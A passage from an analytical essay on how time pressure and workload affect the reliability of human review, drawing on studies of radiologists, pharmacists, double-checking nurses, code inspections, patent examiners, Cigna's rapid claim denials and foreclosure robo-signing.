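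The most likely explanation is that difficult scans take longer to read and are also easier to get wrong. Suppose a radiologist recognises every abnormality she reaches. She spends four minutes on a simple scan, where T is 1 minute, and sixteen minutes on a complicated one, where T is 8 minutes. The detection formula gives her a 2% chance of missing an abnormality on the simple scan and a 14% chance on the complicated one. The longer reading has the higher miss rate, but another sixteen minutes on the complicated scan would reduce its miss rate to 2%.

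The recorded time may also include work on something else. The researchers measured it from the completion of the previous report, so a phone call between two scans would count as time spent on the second. Software researchers have the same problem when they measure review time from upload to approval.

Radiologists also spend longer on an examination when they find something. Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023), in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, recorded reading times in a Norwegian trial of 24,301 women. Tomosynthesis produces a stack of thin images through the breast, which makes some cancers easier to see than on an ordinary mammogram. Radiologists typically spent about 60 seconds on a normal tomosynthesis examination, 77 seconds when they missed a cancer, and 150 seconds when they found one. They must have spent some of the extra time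 after noticing the cancer.

In 13 of 28 subtle cancers that one reader found and the other missed, the reader who missed the cancer had spent less than the median time for a normal examination. Half of normal examinations also take less than the median time, so this does not suggest haste. These readers spent about as long as they would have on a healthy breast, as we would expect if they noticed nothing suspicious.

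Comparing different people is also difficult, because skilled readers may need less time. In the Norwegian trial, speed alone would not have shown a hospital which reader was the best and which was the worst. Those two were the fastest readers, and both typically finished a normal tomosynthesis examination in under 50 seconds. Of the known cancers in their own examinations, one found 41 of 44 (93%) and the other found 20 of 34 (59%). The slowest reader typically took more than two and a half minutes and found 15 of 17 (88%).

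Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin reviewed the debate over whether speed affects radiologists' accuracy in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* in Radiology Business reports that they found no credible connection between the two. Some researchers argue that specialists read familiar scans both faster and better, while others argue that pressure to work faster leads people to overlook findings. Many of the studies were small, and few could account for fatigue, distractions and the length of the working day.

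Muroff and Berlin concluded that speed does not influence accuracy. That goes further than their evidence, because a lack of good studies doesn't show that speed has no effect. Fast radiologists could be as accurate as slow ones, on average, even if every radiologist becomes less accurate when hurried. In the experiment that tested the effect of hurrying, five radiologists had to read CT scans at double speed, and most of them missed more.

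### Reading mammograms in batches

People can also become faster during a session without becoming less accurate. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed 121,652 tomosynthesis examinations read by 15 radiologists. They grouped examinations as one batch if the radiologist left no more than ten minutes between them.

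After adjustment for differences between patients, readers and times of day, the average reading time for a woman without cancer fell from 3.2 to 2.7 minutes over a batch. False positives, in which the radiologist raised a concern about a woman without cancer, fell from 11.5% at the first examination to 9.4% after three. Radiologists found 82.6% of cancers at first and 84.2% later, a difference that could be due to chance.

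If the radiologists had only become more reluctant to raise concerns, they should have found fewer cancers. In the bell-curve model, a change of criterion large enough to produce that drop in false positives would have lowered the share of cancers found from 82.6% to about 79%. The radiologists therefore seem to have become better at telling cancers from harmless features. This may be due to perceptual adaptation, in which the visual system adjusts to a type of image after seeing several in a row.

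The unadjusted fall in false positives was much larger, from 15.5% to 10.5%. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from differences in the patients or the circumstances of the reading. The adjustment may not have removed all such differences.

Longer batches gave a less favourable result in Norway. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings of ordinary mammograms by 148 radiologists:

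| Position in the batch | Median reading time | Cancers found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 35 seconds | 88.6% | 5.4% |
| 60th | 27 seconds | 87.7% | 4.9% |
| 150th | 23 seconds | 85.9% | 4.3% |

A change in how readily readers flag a case could explain these results on its own. In the bell-curve model, the averages for women with and without cancer are about 2.8 standard deviations apart at both the 10th and the 150th positions. Backmann and colleagues estimated that shorter reading times accounted for only 17% of the decline in correctly identified cancers, so a rule that kept each reading at 35 seconds might not prevent most of the decline.

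The two studies are compatible because they cover different parts of a session. Abbey and colleagues found an improvement over the first few examinations, while Backmann and colleagues left the first three out of their main analysis and followed much longer batches. The randomised English trial of reading order found no loss of cancer detection, but its batches had only about 40 women, and in Norway the share of cancers found fell by less than one percentage point over the first 40 positions.

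Backmann and colleagues left out the first three examinations because they included unusually many cancers. They suspected that staff sometimes told a radiologist about a worrying mammogram and that the radiologist then read it first. In a simple comparison of early and late readings, some of the effect of this advance warning would have looked like the benefit of being fresh. The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had raised a concern that led to its diagnosis, so it overestimates the share of all cancers that radiologists found.

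### The dispute over workload limits

Professional bodies have set different limits despite the uncertain evidence. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that radiologists read at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, including no more than two complex ones. The Japanese College of Radiology recommended a maximum of four an hour in 2022. The American College of Radiology has set no limit. Over a nine-hour shift, the British and Japanese limits would allow 54 and 36 examinations, while the proposed American limit would allow 19 to 26.

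A group of radiologists and vision scientists reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that it was not enough to set limits on caseload, speed or working hours. They accepted that too much work must reduce accuracy at some point, but argued that nobody knew where that point was and that it probably differed between people and types of scan. They warned that limits could leave scans unread or make the working day longer. As a precedent, they cited the 80-hour weekly limit for American trainee doctors, which one of its originators admitted he had worked out by "informal reasoning". Trainees slept better under the limits on their hours, but studies did not find a consistent benefit to patients.

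The later study of shift volume answers only part of this objection. It links volume to errors at one hospital, but it doesn't show that the same radiologists would make fewer errors if managers gave them fewer scans. A trial that randomly assigned worklist length could test that. Even if shorter worklists reduced errors, a hospital would have to weigh that benefit against the harm from delayed diagnoses.

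### Seconds per image as evidence of negligence

Lawyers have used reading speed against individual radiologists. In the malpractice case mentioned earlier, a 64-year-old Florida man on blood thinners had hit his head on a filing cabinet. The radiologist reported a scalp bruise but no bleeding around the brain. The hospital sent the man home, and he later died of a massive haemorrhage.

The scan contained 691 images of the head and neck, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Bulletin* (2020). The patient's lawyer calculated that the radiologist's six and a half minutes allowed about half a second per image, and told a newspaper "that is insanity". Stempniak's *$2M settlement after subpoena of radiologist's keystrokes finds lax CT reading* reports that the defendants denied wrongdoing and settled for $2 million days before the trial. No court decided whether the radiologist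 had read the scan too quickly.

Seconds per image is a poor measure of care because radiologists scroll through a CT scan rather than studying its images one at a time. The number of images also depends on how the computer divides the scan. Slices 1 mm thick produce five times as many images as 5 mm slices of the same part of the body. A scan may also include several views of the same tissue, some of which a radiologist opens only to settle a question.

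The reviewers who opposed workload limits estimated that American radiologists have less than a second per CT image on an ordinary working day. They concluded that reading at this speed was the current standard of care and therefore not negligent in itself. That is a reasonable defence of a radiologist who works at the typical speed, but it doesn't show that the speed is safe.

Lawsuits also arise only from cases that went wrong. As ACR Bulletin points out, nobody would have complained about the speed if the report had been correct. To judge whether the radiologist was careless, a court would need to know how long they usually spent on similar scans and how often readings of that length missed a haemorrhage. Even without such data, an extreme speed like Daniel's could be strong evidence of carelessness.

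Another patient's lawyer used a radiologist's total workload as evidence, accusing the radiologist of reading "too many X-ray examinations", according to Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers*. Employers usually have more control over worklist size than individual radiologists do, so this argument could shift some of the blame to management.

### How pharmacists verify orders

Hospital pharmacists do a similar review when they check doctors' orders for medicines. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes this process, called order verification. Before the patient receives the medicine, a pharmacist checks whether the dose, frequency, duration and method of delivery are appropriate. The pharmacist also considers the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. American hospital inspectors expect pharmacists to review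 every order in advance, except in emergencies and a few other situations, so nominal coverage should be close to 100% however busy the pharmacy is.

A study at a large hospital in Houston examined what happens as the workload rises. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* covers 1,887,751 orders, 50 pharmacists and 92 reported errors from July 2011 to June 2012. The most common errors were a wrong dose or a wrong drug. Pharmacy Times gives the error rate at three levels of workload:

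| Orders verified per pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 |

These rates appear to conflict with the overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders. If a "shift" meant one pharmacist's working day, 92 errors would imply no more than about 3,600 shifts even at the lowest rate, averaging nearly 530 orders each. But shifts that busy belong in the top band, which has a much higher error rate.

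The figures are consistent if a shift means a working period for the whole pharmacy. Three shifts a day would give 1,098 over the year, with an average of 8.4 errors per 100 shifts, which is within the published range. The workload bands would then describe the average number of orders per pharmacist on duty. This reading is an inference from the totals, but the figures are inconsistent under the other one.

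### More orders or more risk per order

Errors per shift can rise simply because pharmacists verify more orders. If the risk is one error per 20,000 orders, a pharmacy that doubles its orders will have twice as many errors even if its pharmacists check each order as well as before.

The Houston figures give a rough idea of how much of the increase this could explain. Suppose the same number of pharmacists work each shift and verify an average of 150 orders each in the lowest band and 300 in the middle one. The number of orders doubles, but errors per shift rise 3.3-fold, so the risk per order rises by about 60%. If the average in the top band is 450, orders rise by another 50% while errors rise by less than a third, so the risk per order falls slightly. Different averages within these wide bands, or different numbers of pharmacists, would change these results.

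Hiring more pharmacists reduces a hospital's total errors only if a lighter workload makes each check more reliable. If the risk per order is constant, each pharmacist will make fewer errors, but the total will stay the same because the number of orders hasn't changed. The radiology study measured errors per examination, so it provides better evidence that a lighter workload improves reliability.

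Other differences between shifts make the Houston result harder to interpret. Error rates were highest in the evening and lowest at night, and higher on weekdays than at weekends. Evening and weekday orders may have been more complicated, or more colleagues may have been present to notice and report mistakes.

### Errors missing from voluntary reports

The Houston study counted only errors that staff recognised and voluntarily reported. A wrong dose with no obvious effect may not have prompted a report. The published rates imply that about 71 of the 92 errors reached a patient without causing harm, 19 were near misses and 2 caused harm.

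Figures from another hospital suggest that many errors were missing from the reports. Ho, Brown and Millin (1992), in *Characterization of Errors Detected During Central Order Review*, found that pharmacists at a Canadian teaching hospital caught 1,330 prescribing errors in 237,798 orders, or 5.6 per 1,000. At that rate, the Houston pharmacists would have caught about 10,600. If they missed only 92 more, their miss rate was below 1%, which would be very low for human checking. The comparison can't provide a true miss rate, because the hospitals used different systems about 20 years apart.

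Under-reporting could also distort the relationship with workload. Pharmacists on a hectic shift may have no time to file reports, which would make busy shifts look safer than they are. The low number of reports only weakly supports the conclusion of Kevin Garey, one of the Houston researchers, who told Pharmacy Times that the study showed "how remarkably safe" verification was overall.

Pharmacists often blame their workload for errors. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey in Nebraska, a third of the pharmacists said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months. One wrote that "most of the errors I remember were under horrendous workloads". Such memories help identify problems, but people may remember an error from a very busy day more readily than one from an ordinary day.

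### Interacting drugs and verification time

In *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007) used three months of insurance claims, rather than voluntary reports, to find cases where a pharmacy had dispensed two drugs that can interact dangerously. They combined the claims with a survey of community pharmacies in 18 American metropolitan areas. Each extra prescription per pharmacist per hour was associated with a 3% higher risk of dispensing such a combination. If the increases compound, ten extra prescriptions an hour would correspond to a risk about a third higher.

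Claims show what a pharmacy dispensed, even if nobody noticed a problem, but not why. A pharmacist may have missed the drug interaction, or may have called the doctor and agreed that the benefits outweighed the risk. AHRQ PSNet's *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (2010), a summary by a US government patient safety service, notes that the study did not test whether the combinations harmed anyone. Busy pharmacies may also serve more patients who take several drugs, which would make interactions more likely.

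Orders that look more complicated don't always take much longer to verify. At one academic hospital, researchers used screen recordings to time pharmacists on 90 orders, 30 at each of three levels of complexity. Low-complexity orders took an average of 8 seconds, moderate ones 24 and high-complexity ones 19. The main analysis found no significant differences between these averages, though the groups were small and times varied widely. A different analysis found a significant difference between the high and low groups. The researchers had classified each order mainly by the drug, and a risky drug at a familiar dose may need less thought than a routine drug for a patient with failing kidneys.

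At these speeds, a pharmacist could verify 400 orders in about 1 to 2.75 hours, well within an eight-hour shift. If the Houston pharmacists worked at a similar pace, the busiest shifts would still have met Naito's condition that the work fit within the available hours. They may therefore have had enough time to read the orders. Interruptions, other duties or a long run of correct orders could have made them less likely to notice a wrong dose.

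## Whether a second checker adds protection

Many organisations ask a second person to check important work in case the first misses something. The earlier formula for two reviewers predicts a large benefit if they miss errors independently. Much of the evidence on whether this benefit occurs in practice comes from hospitals, where nurses often have to check medicines in pairs.

### Independent and primed checks

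Suppose a doctor prescribes 10 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 18 kg, so the child needs 180 mg. The drug is a liquid with 50 mg in each millilitre, which makes the dose 3.6 ml. Maya, the nurse preparing the dose, swaps the digits and draws up 6.3 ml.

In an *independent double check*, the second person works without knowing the first person's result. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, recommends that the checker calculate the dose from scratch, without knowing the first person's method either. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, describe three steps for counting pills that also work for a dose. Maya's colleague Tom calculates the volume himself from the prescription and the child's weight, writes down 3.6 ml, and only then compares his figure with Maya's. Because the figures differ, they both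 go back over their calculations.

In a *primed check*, Tom learns Maya's result before he does his own check. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" If Maya asks Tom to check 6.3 ml, he may confirm that the syringe holds 6.3 ml without working out how much it should hold.

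Full independence is possible for a calculation but not for every kind of check. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that someone comparing a label with a prescription has to read one first, and then knows what to expect from the other. They distinguish both tasks from a *plausibility review*, in which a professional uses their own knowledge to judge whether the prescription makes sense. Code review is mostly this kind of judgement, but a team could still hide Ruth's comments and approval until Daniel has finished his own review.

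### Double checks in a children's hospital

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines and explained how to do one. The observers recorded what kind of check the nurses made. A reviewer who did not know this then compared each dose with the patient's records to look for errors.

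The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 36 of these (1%) an independent check and 3,296 (92.5%) a primed check. The other 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none. A hospital that counted both independent and primed checks could have reported 93.5% coverage.

There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could involve several. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study found no clear benefit from primed checks, but its results don't rule out a useful one. It included too few independent checks to test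 whether they work.

For another 1,577 doses, double checking was optional. Nurses chose it for 416 of them. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for these checks, and a colleague may pay more attention when someone is unsure and asks for help. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in ways the observers did not record.

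Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours a day.

### Trials of double checking

Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double checking in hospitals and rated only three as good quality. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that double checking reduces errors. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that all seven studies that tested the effect had found fewer errors with double checks.

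That reply overstates the evidence. In one of the seven studies, 9 of the 10 errors made under double checking reached patients, compared with 16 of the 23 made under single checking. Another study used anonymous self-reports to count errors in the double-check group but medical records in the single-check group, which probably made double checking look better than it was. The largest trial, with 129,234 doses, found 2.1 errors per 1,000 with double checks and 3.0 with single checks, but it relied partly on voluntary reports.

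Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, planted two errors in a simulated patient's care. According to Koyama and colleagues, 54% of nurses in the single-check group noticed the wrong drug, compared with 100% in the double-check group. For the wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%. The groups handled different drugs, so the second check may not explain the whole difference. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the dose error was harder to find because nurses could not detect it by comparing labels and had to use their own knowledge.

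A larger simulation trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals work in pairs. Each pair gave some medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses.

| Nurses | Errors found with single checks | Errors found with independent double checks |
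|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The improvement was significant overall and among experienced nurses. The apparent decline among less experienced nurses could be due to chance. Double checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and missed them independently, they would catch about 89% together. They actually caught 78%, so double checking produced about half of the predicted gain. The nurses' misses were evidently not independent, even though they checked separately.

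The trial had no primed checks, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from independence. Errors were also far more common than most checkers would expect at work, which may have kept the nurses alert.

### A second pharmacist for cancer drugs

Stonerock, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pharmacist Dual Verification of Anticancer Therapy*, examined about 300,000 cancer drug orders at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. After one pharmacist approved an order, a second had to verify it. During the second check, 7,634 orders (2.6%) changed. The most common changes were to the rate at which patients received the drug, the start time and notes between pharmacy staff. Only 99 orders (0.03%) had a dose change of more than 10%.

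These low figures could mean that the first pharmacists left few errors, or that the second pharmacists missed most of those that remained. Suppose all 99 large dose changes corrected errors. The record of changes would be the same whether the second pharmacists caught 90% of about 110 such errors and missed 11, or caught only 10% of about 990 and missed 891.

Some evidence suggests that second checks miss errors. Gundrum, Brown and Collingridge (2021), in *Chemotherapy order second check and error discovery rates by pharmacists and technicians*, found that pharmacists and specially trained technicians agreed 96.8% of the time, but that the technicians correctly identified more errors. High agreement is therefore poor evidence of good checking, since two people who approved every order would agree 100% of the time.

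A check that rarely changes anything can still be worthwhile. The 99 large dose changes occurred over two and a half years, or about one every nine days, and a wrong dose of a cancer drug can be very dangerous. But pharmacists made about 3,000 second checks for each of those changes. Ten drugs accounted for more than half of the changes, so a hospital could concentrate its second checks on the drugs most likely to need them.

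The share of orders that changed also doesn't show what would happen without the second check, because the first pharmacists might check more carefully if they knew nobody would check after them.

### More reviewers for the same code

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues varied the number of reviewers who inspected new code at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned 88 inspections to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, but did not test two teams of four. They measured defects found per 1,000 lines, as the Cisco study did, but random assignment makes their comparison fairer because it tends to even out differences in the code.

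The paper's abstract reports no significant effect on detection, but the detailed results show that a single reviewer found fewer defects than a team of two or four. Only seven inspections had a single reviewer, because the researchers stopped using single reviewers early to avoid putting the product at risk. Teams of four did no better than teams of two, and splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams made no difference.

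The result for teams of four is puzzling because reviewers in a typical inspection arrived at the meeting with no defects in common, so four people should have found more than two. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams, which rejected more of the reported problems in their meetings, may have dismissed some real defects. The experiment also included only 13 inspections by a single team of four, which could have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

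The lack of overlap also suggests that each reviewer missed many defects. If two people independently caught 70% of defects each, about 54% of the defects they found would be on both lists. If they caught 10% each, the overlap would be about 5%. But the inspections typically found only about four defects in 300 lines, so chance could have greatly affected the overlap. The overlap may also have been low because reviewers were good at spotting different kinds of defects.

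### Why two checkers miss the same error

Two people can work separately and still rely on the same wrong information. Suppose someone entered the child's weight in pounds, so the chart shows 40 kg instead of 18 kg. Maya and Tom each calculate a dose of 400 mg, and the child receives more than twice the right amount. ISMP warns that even independent checks often miss errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label, because both people face the same problem. American cancer-care standards described in ONS's *Is an independent double check with two chemotherapy competent professionals required* call for checking the figures used in a calculation as well as the calculation itself. If Tom checked the weight, he might notice that 40 kg looks wrong for such a small child. Ruth and Daniel could likewise both miss the double payment if they assumed that customers click only once.

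A check can also fail after someone notices an error, if that person defers to a colleague. According to ISMP, more experienced nurses in the simulation by Douglass and colleagues sometimes talked a junior colleague out of acting on a suspected error. Like Ines, these junior nurses saw a problem but let the work go ahead.

People may also try less hard because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. Psychologists call reduced effort in a group *social loafing*. In the 2026 trial, less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a double check. If two people who would each catch 70% of errors alone each caught only 45% because they relied on each other, together they would catch about 70%, the same as one person checking alone.

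Sometimes the second check covers very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff typically completed only one of seven double-check items. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but missed it. Emergencies leave little time for careful checking, so routine checks may work better.

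### What a second approval adds to the record

A second signature usually doesn't show whether the check was independent. Health PEI, the health service of Prince Edward Island, Canada, tells nurses to sign the medication record after their colleague to show they have done an independent double check. A nurse working alone can do both checks by doing another task before looking again. This may catch some slips, but ISMP says people are better at finding other people's errors than their own. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026) also warns that a documented double check may not have been independent or attentive.

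A second approval doesn't raise nominal coverage, because an item with two approvals still counts as one reviewed item. Needing two people to agree does make it harder for one person to push through harmful code alone. A team could separately report the share of changes with two approvals, but that wouldn't show how much either person had read, or whether the second approved because the first already had.

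How much a second reviewer changes effective coverage depends on how many defects they catch that the first would have missed. In the earlier model, Ruth's forty-minute review had a 0.80 chance of catching a defect and Daniel's ten-second review had a 0.03 chance. Even if Daniel caught only defects that Ruth missed, the pair's chance would be 0.83. If Ruth read for only ten minutes because she expected Daniel to check the change too, her chance would fall to 0.69 and the pair's to at most 0.72. The shop would then have less protection than the 0.80 from Ruth's careful review alone, despite having two approvals on record.

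## Rubber-stamping cases and what the law counts as review

Ruth might shorten her review because she expects Daniel to check the change too. An employer can also shorten reviews by allowing less time for each item. The effect of such a cut is easier to measure at the US Patent Office, where examiners get less time per application with each promotion. It is harder to measure from hospital records, because busy shifts differ from quiet ones in other ways.

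### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and more than an obvious step beyond what people already knew. To find out, the examiner searches the *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and publications. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, but the office allows more time in complicated fields and less for senior staff. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used data on 1.4 million applications to follow about 9,000 examiners as they rose through the pay grades:

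| Pay grade | Hours allowed, artificial intelligence | Hours allowed, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| GS-13, able to sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 |

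Examiners who reached the top grade had about half their original hours and granted patents much more often. The increase was smaller, at 10.3 percentage points, when the researchers adjusted separately for years of experience. The office granted 68% of applications overall.

Examiners also seem to have searched less. The prior art listed on an issued patent comes partly from the applicant and partly from the examiner. The examiner's share averaged 55% and fell by two to five points between the lowest and highest grades. Examiners also based fewer of their rejections on obviousness, which takes the longest to establish because they usually have to combine several earlier documents.

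To judge whether the extra patents were valid, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices allowed 44% of these American patents, but the figure was seven percentage points lower for patents from GS-14 examiners than for those from GS-7 examiners. This is evidence that the extra patents were weaker than average, but it doesn't prove that any particular one was invalid, because the foreign offices make mistakes too.

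The loss of time probably caused these changes. The researchers compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so they weren't just comparing strict examiners with lenient ones. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical group, which makes it unlikely that senior staff get easier cases. The researchers also checked how often applicants had already filed in Europe or Japan, which an examiner can't influence, and found no meaningful change with promotion.

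The timing of the changes in grant rates also fits this explanation. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell among examiners who stayed at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five points lower than on arrival. If examiners had grown more lenient with age or higher pay, their grant rates should have kept rising between promotions, because they kept gaining experience and pay rises.

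Another possible explanation is that examiners became careless with less supervision, since the last two promotions let them sign some or all of their decisions without a senior colleague's approval. But 14.8 of the 18.6 points came before those promotions. Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks earlier, but argue that this wouldn't explain why obviousness rejections fell most. This argument is weaker than the one from timing, because an examiner who wanted to avoid work would probably also start with the most laborious part.

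The law requires patent examiners to give reasons for rejecting an application, but not for allowing one. This helps explain why hurried examiners grant more patents rather than making more mistakes in both directions. GitHub's review form similarly requires a comment from reviewers who request changes, but not from those who approve.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. Rejections would rise from 32% to 46% of applications. If all the extra rejections were correct, the office would have been missing at least 30% of the applications it should have rejected (14 out of 46). That is a big assumption, but it gives a rough idea of how much halving examiners' time might matter.

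Naito cites the patent study to support the condition that reviewing work must fit within capacity. The study shows that review gets worse as time gets shorter, but it doesn't show a point at which review stops working. The grant rate rose after all six promotions, and no single cut in hours stands out, which fits a smooth detection curve better than a threshold.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

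Patent examiners at the top grade still had at least ten hours for each application. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. The figure came from internal documents and covered more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022.

In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can deny it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

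Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system didn't deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. When ProPublica asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna said that description was "incorrect" but declined to elaborate.

The system made sense financially only if reviews were very cheap. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A proper review would probably have cost more. Until then, Cigna had paid for the test without reviewing any of the claims, which was no more careful but did patients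 no financial harm.

Some of the denials were wrong. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed his deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never have been re-examined, so the number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of how many denials were mistaken.

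Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let part of the case continue (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). According to Courthouse News, he also dismissed the claims of three patients because Cigna said PxDx had not handled their cases. Patients can't easily check this, since only the insurer has the records. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

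No court had decided by August 2026 whether the reviews were lawful. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The two remaining named plaintiffs planned to ask the court in October to let them represent a larger group of patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

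### Unread foreclosure papers

Some American mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments on behalf of lenders, had a similar problem with sworn statements. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home, and it usually supports its case with an affidavit in which an employee swears to have personal knowledge of the debt. Around 2010, it emerged that employees were signing these affidavits in bulk without reading them, a practice that became known as "robo-signing".

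Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for the servicer GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. He checked the borrower's name and the figures but didn't know what else the affidavits contained. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court upheld a finding of bad faith over one of his affidavits.

Many of the unread affidavits may still have been right about the debt. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They criticised the servicers for filing affidavits whose signers hadn't checked the facts, but found that the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their payments. That doesn't excuse the false oaths, because courts rely on the signer's claim to have checked the facts, and without a real check nobody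 would have noticed when the debt was wrong.

In 2012, GMAC's parent company and four other large servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required people who signed affidavits to review the evidence themselves. It also banned volume bonuses that encouraged "undue haste", a cause of rubber-stamping.

### Whether an average can prove that nobody looked

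Cigna's average is more informative than the seconds-per-image figure in the malpractice case against a radiologist, because each claim was a separate decision. But ProPublica's report doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time. If the average is the time a batch was open divided by the number of claims in it, it measures how long the doctors took to sign, but not whether they looked at any particular claim.

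An average this low still strictly limits how many careful reviews there could have been. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. That is enough time for one-minute reviews of 2% of the cases, with none left for the rest. So no more than about 6,000 patients could have had even a one-minute review, and the average can't show whether a particular patient was one of them.

The number of denials provides a check that doesn't depend on Cigna's timing. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each.

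The same calculation for Stephan is less conclusive. If he signed 10,000 documents in a month of 160 working hours, he had an average of 58 seconds for each. That might be enough to check a short form, but he could also have spent about two minutes on each of half the documents and not read the rest. His testimony is much better evidence than the average because he described which parts he checked and which he didn't.

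The most useful evidence about Cigna also comes from people who knew the system. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed it, told ProPublica that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". If the doctors didn't see patients' files, more time would have helped little, because a mismatch between two codes doesn't show why a patient needed the test. In the detection formula, q is close to zero for any mistake that only the file would reveal, however large t becomes.

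Quick denials can reasonably be defended in some cases. If an insurance plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the patient's file can't change the answer. The important review then takes place when doctors write the list of tests covered for each diagnosis, and the later signature is a formality. But this defence doesn't apply when a test is denied as medically unnecessary, because medical necessity can depend on the patient.

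### Counting partly examined slides

American laboratories count reviews in cytology differently depending on how much the reviewer examined. Cytology is the examination of cells under a microscope, and it includes screening cervical smears for signs of cancer. Congress tightened laboratory regulation in 1988 after the press reported that overworked staff had missed cancers.

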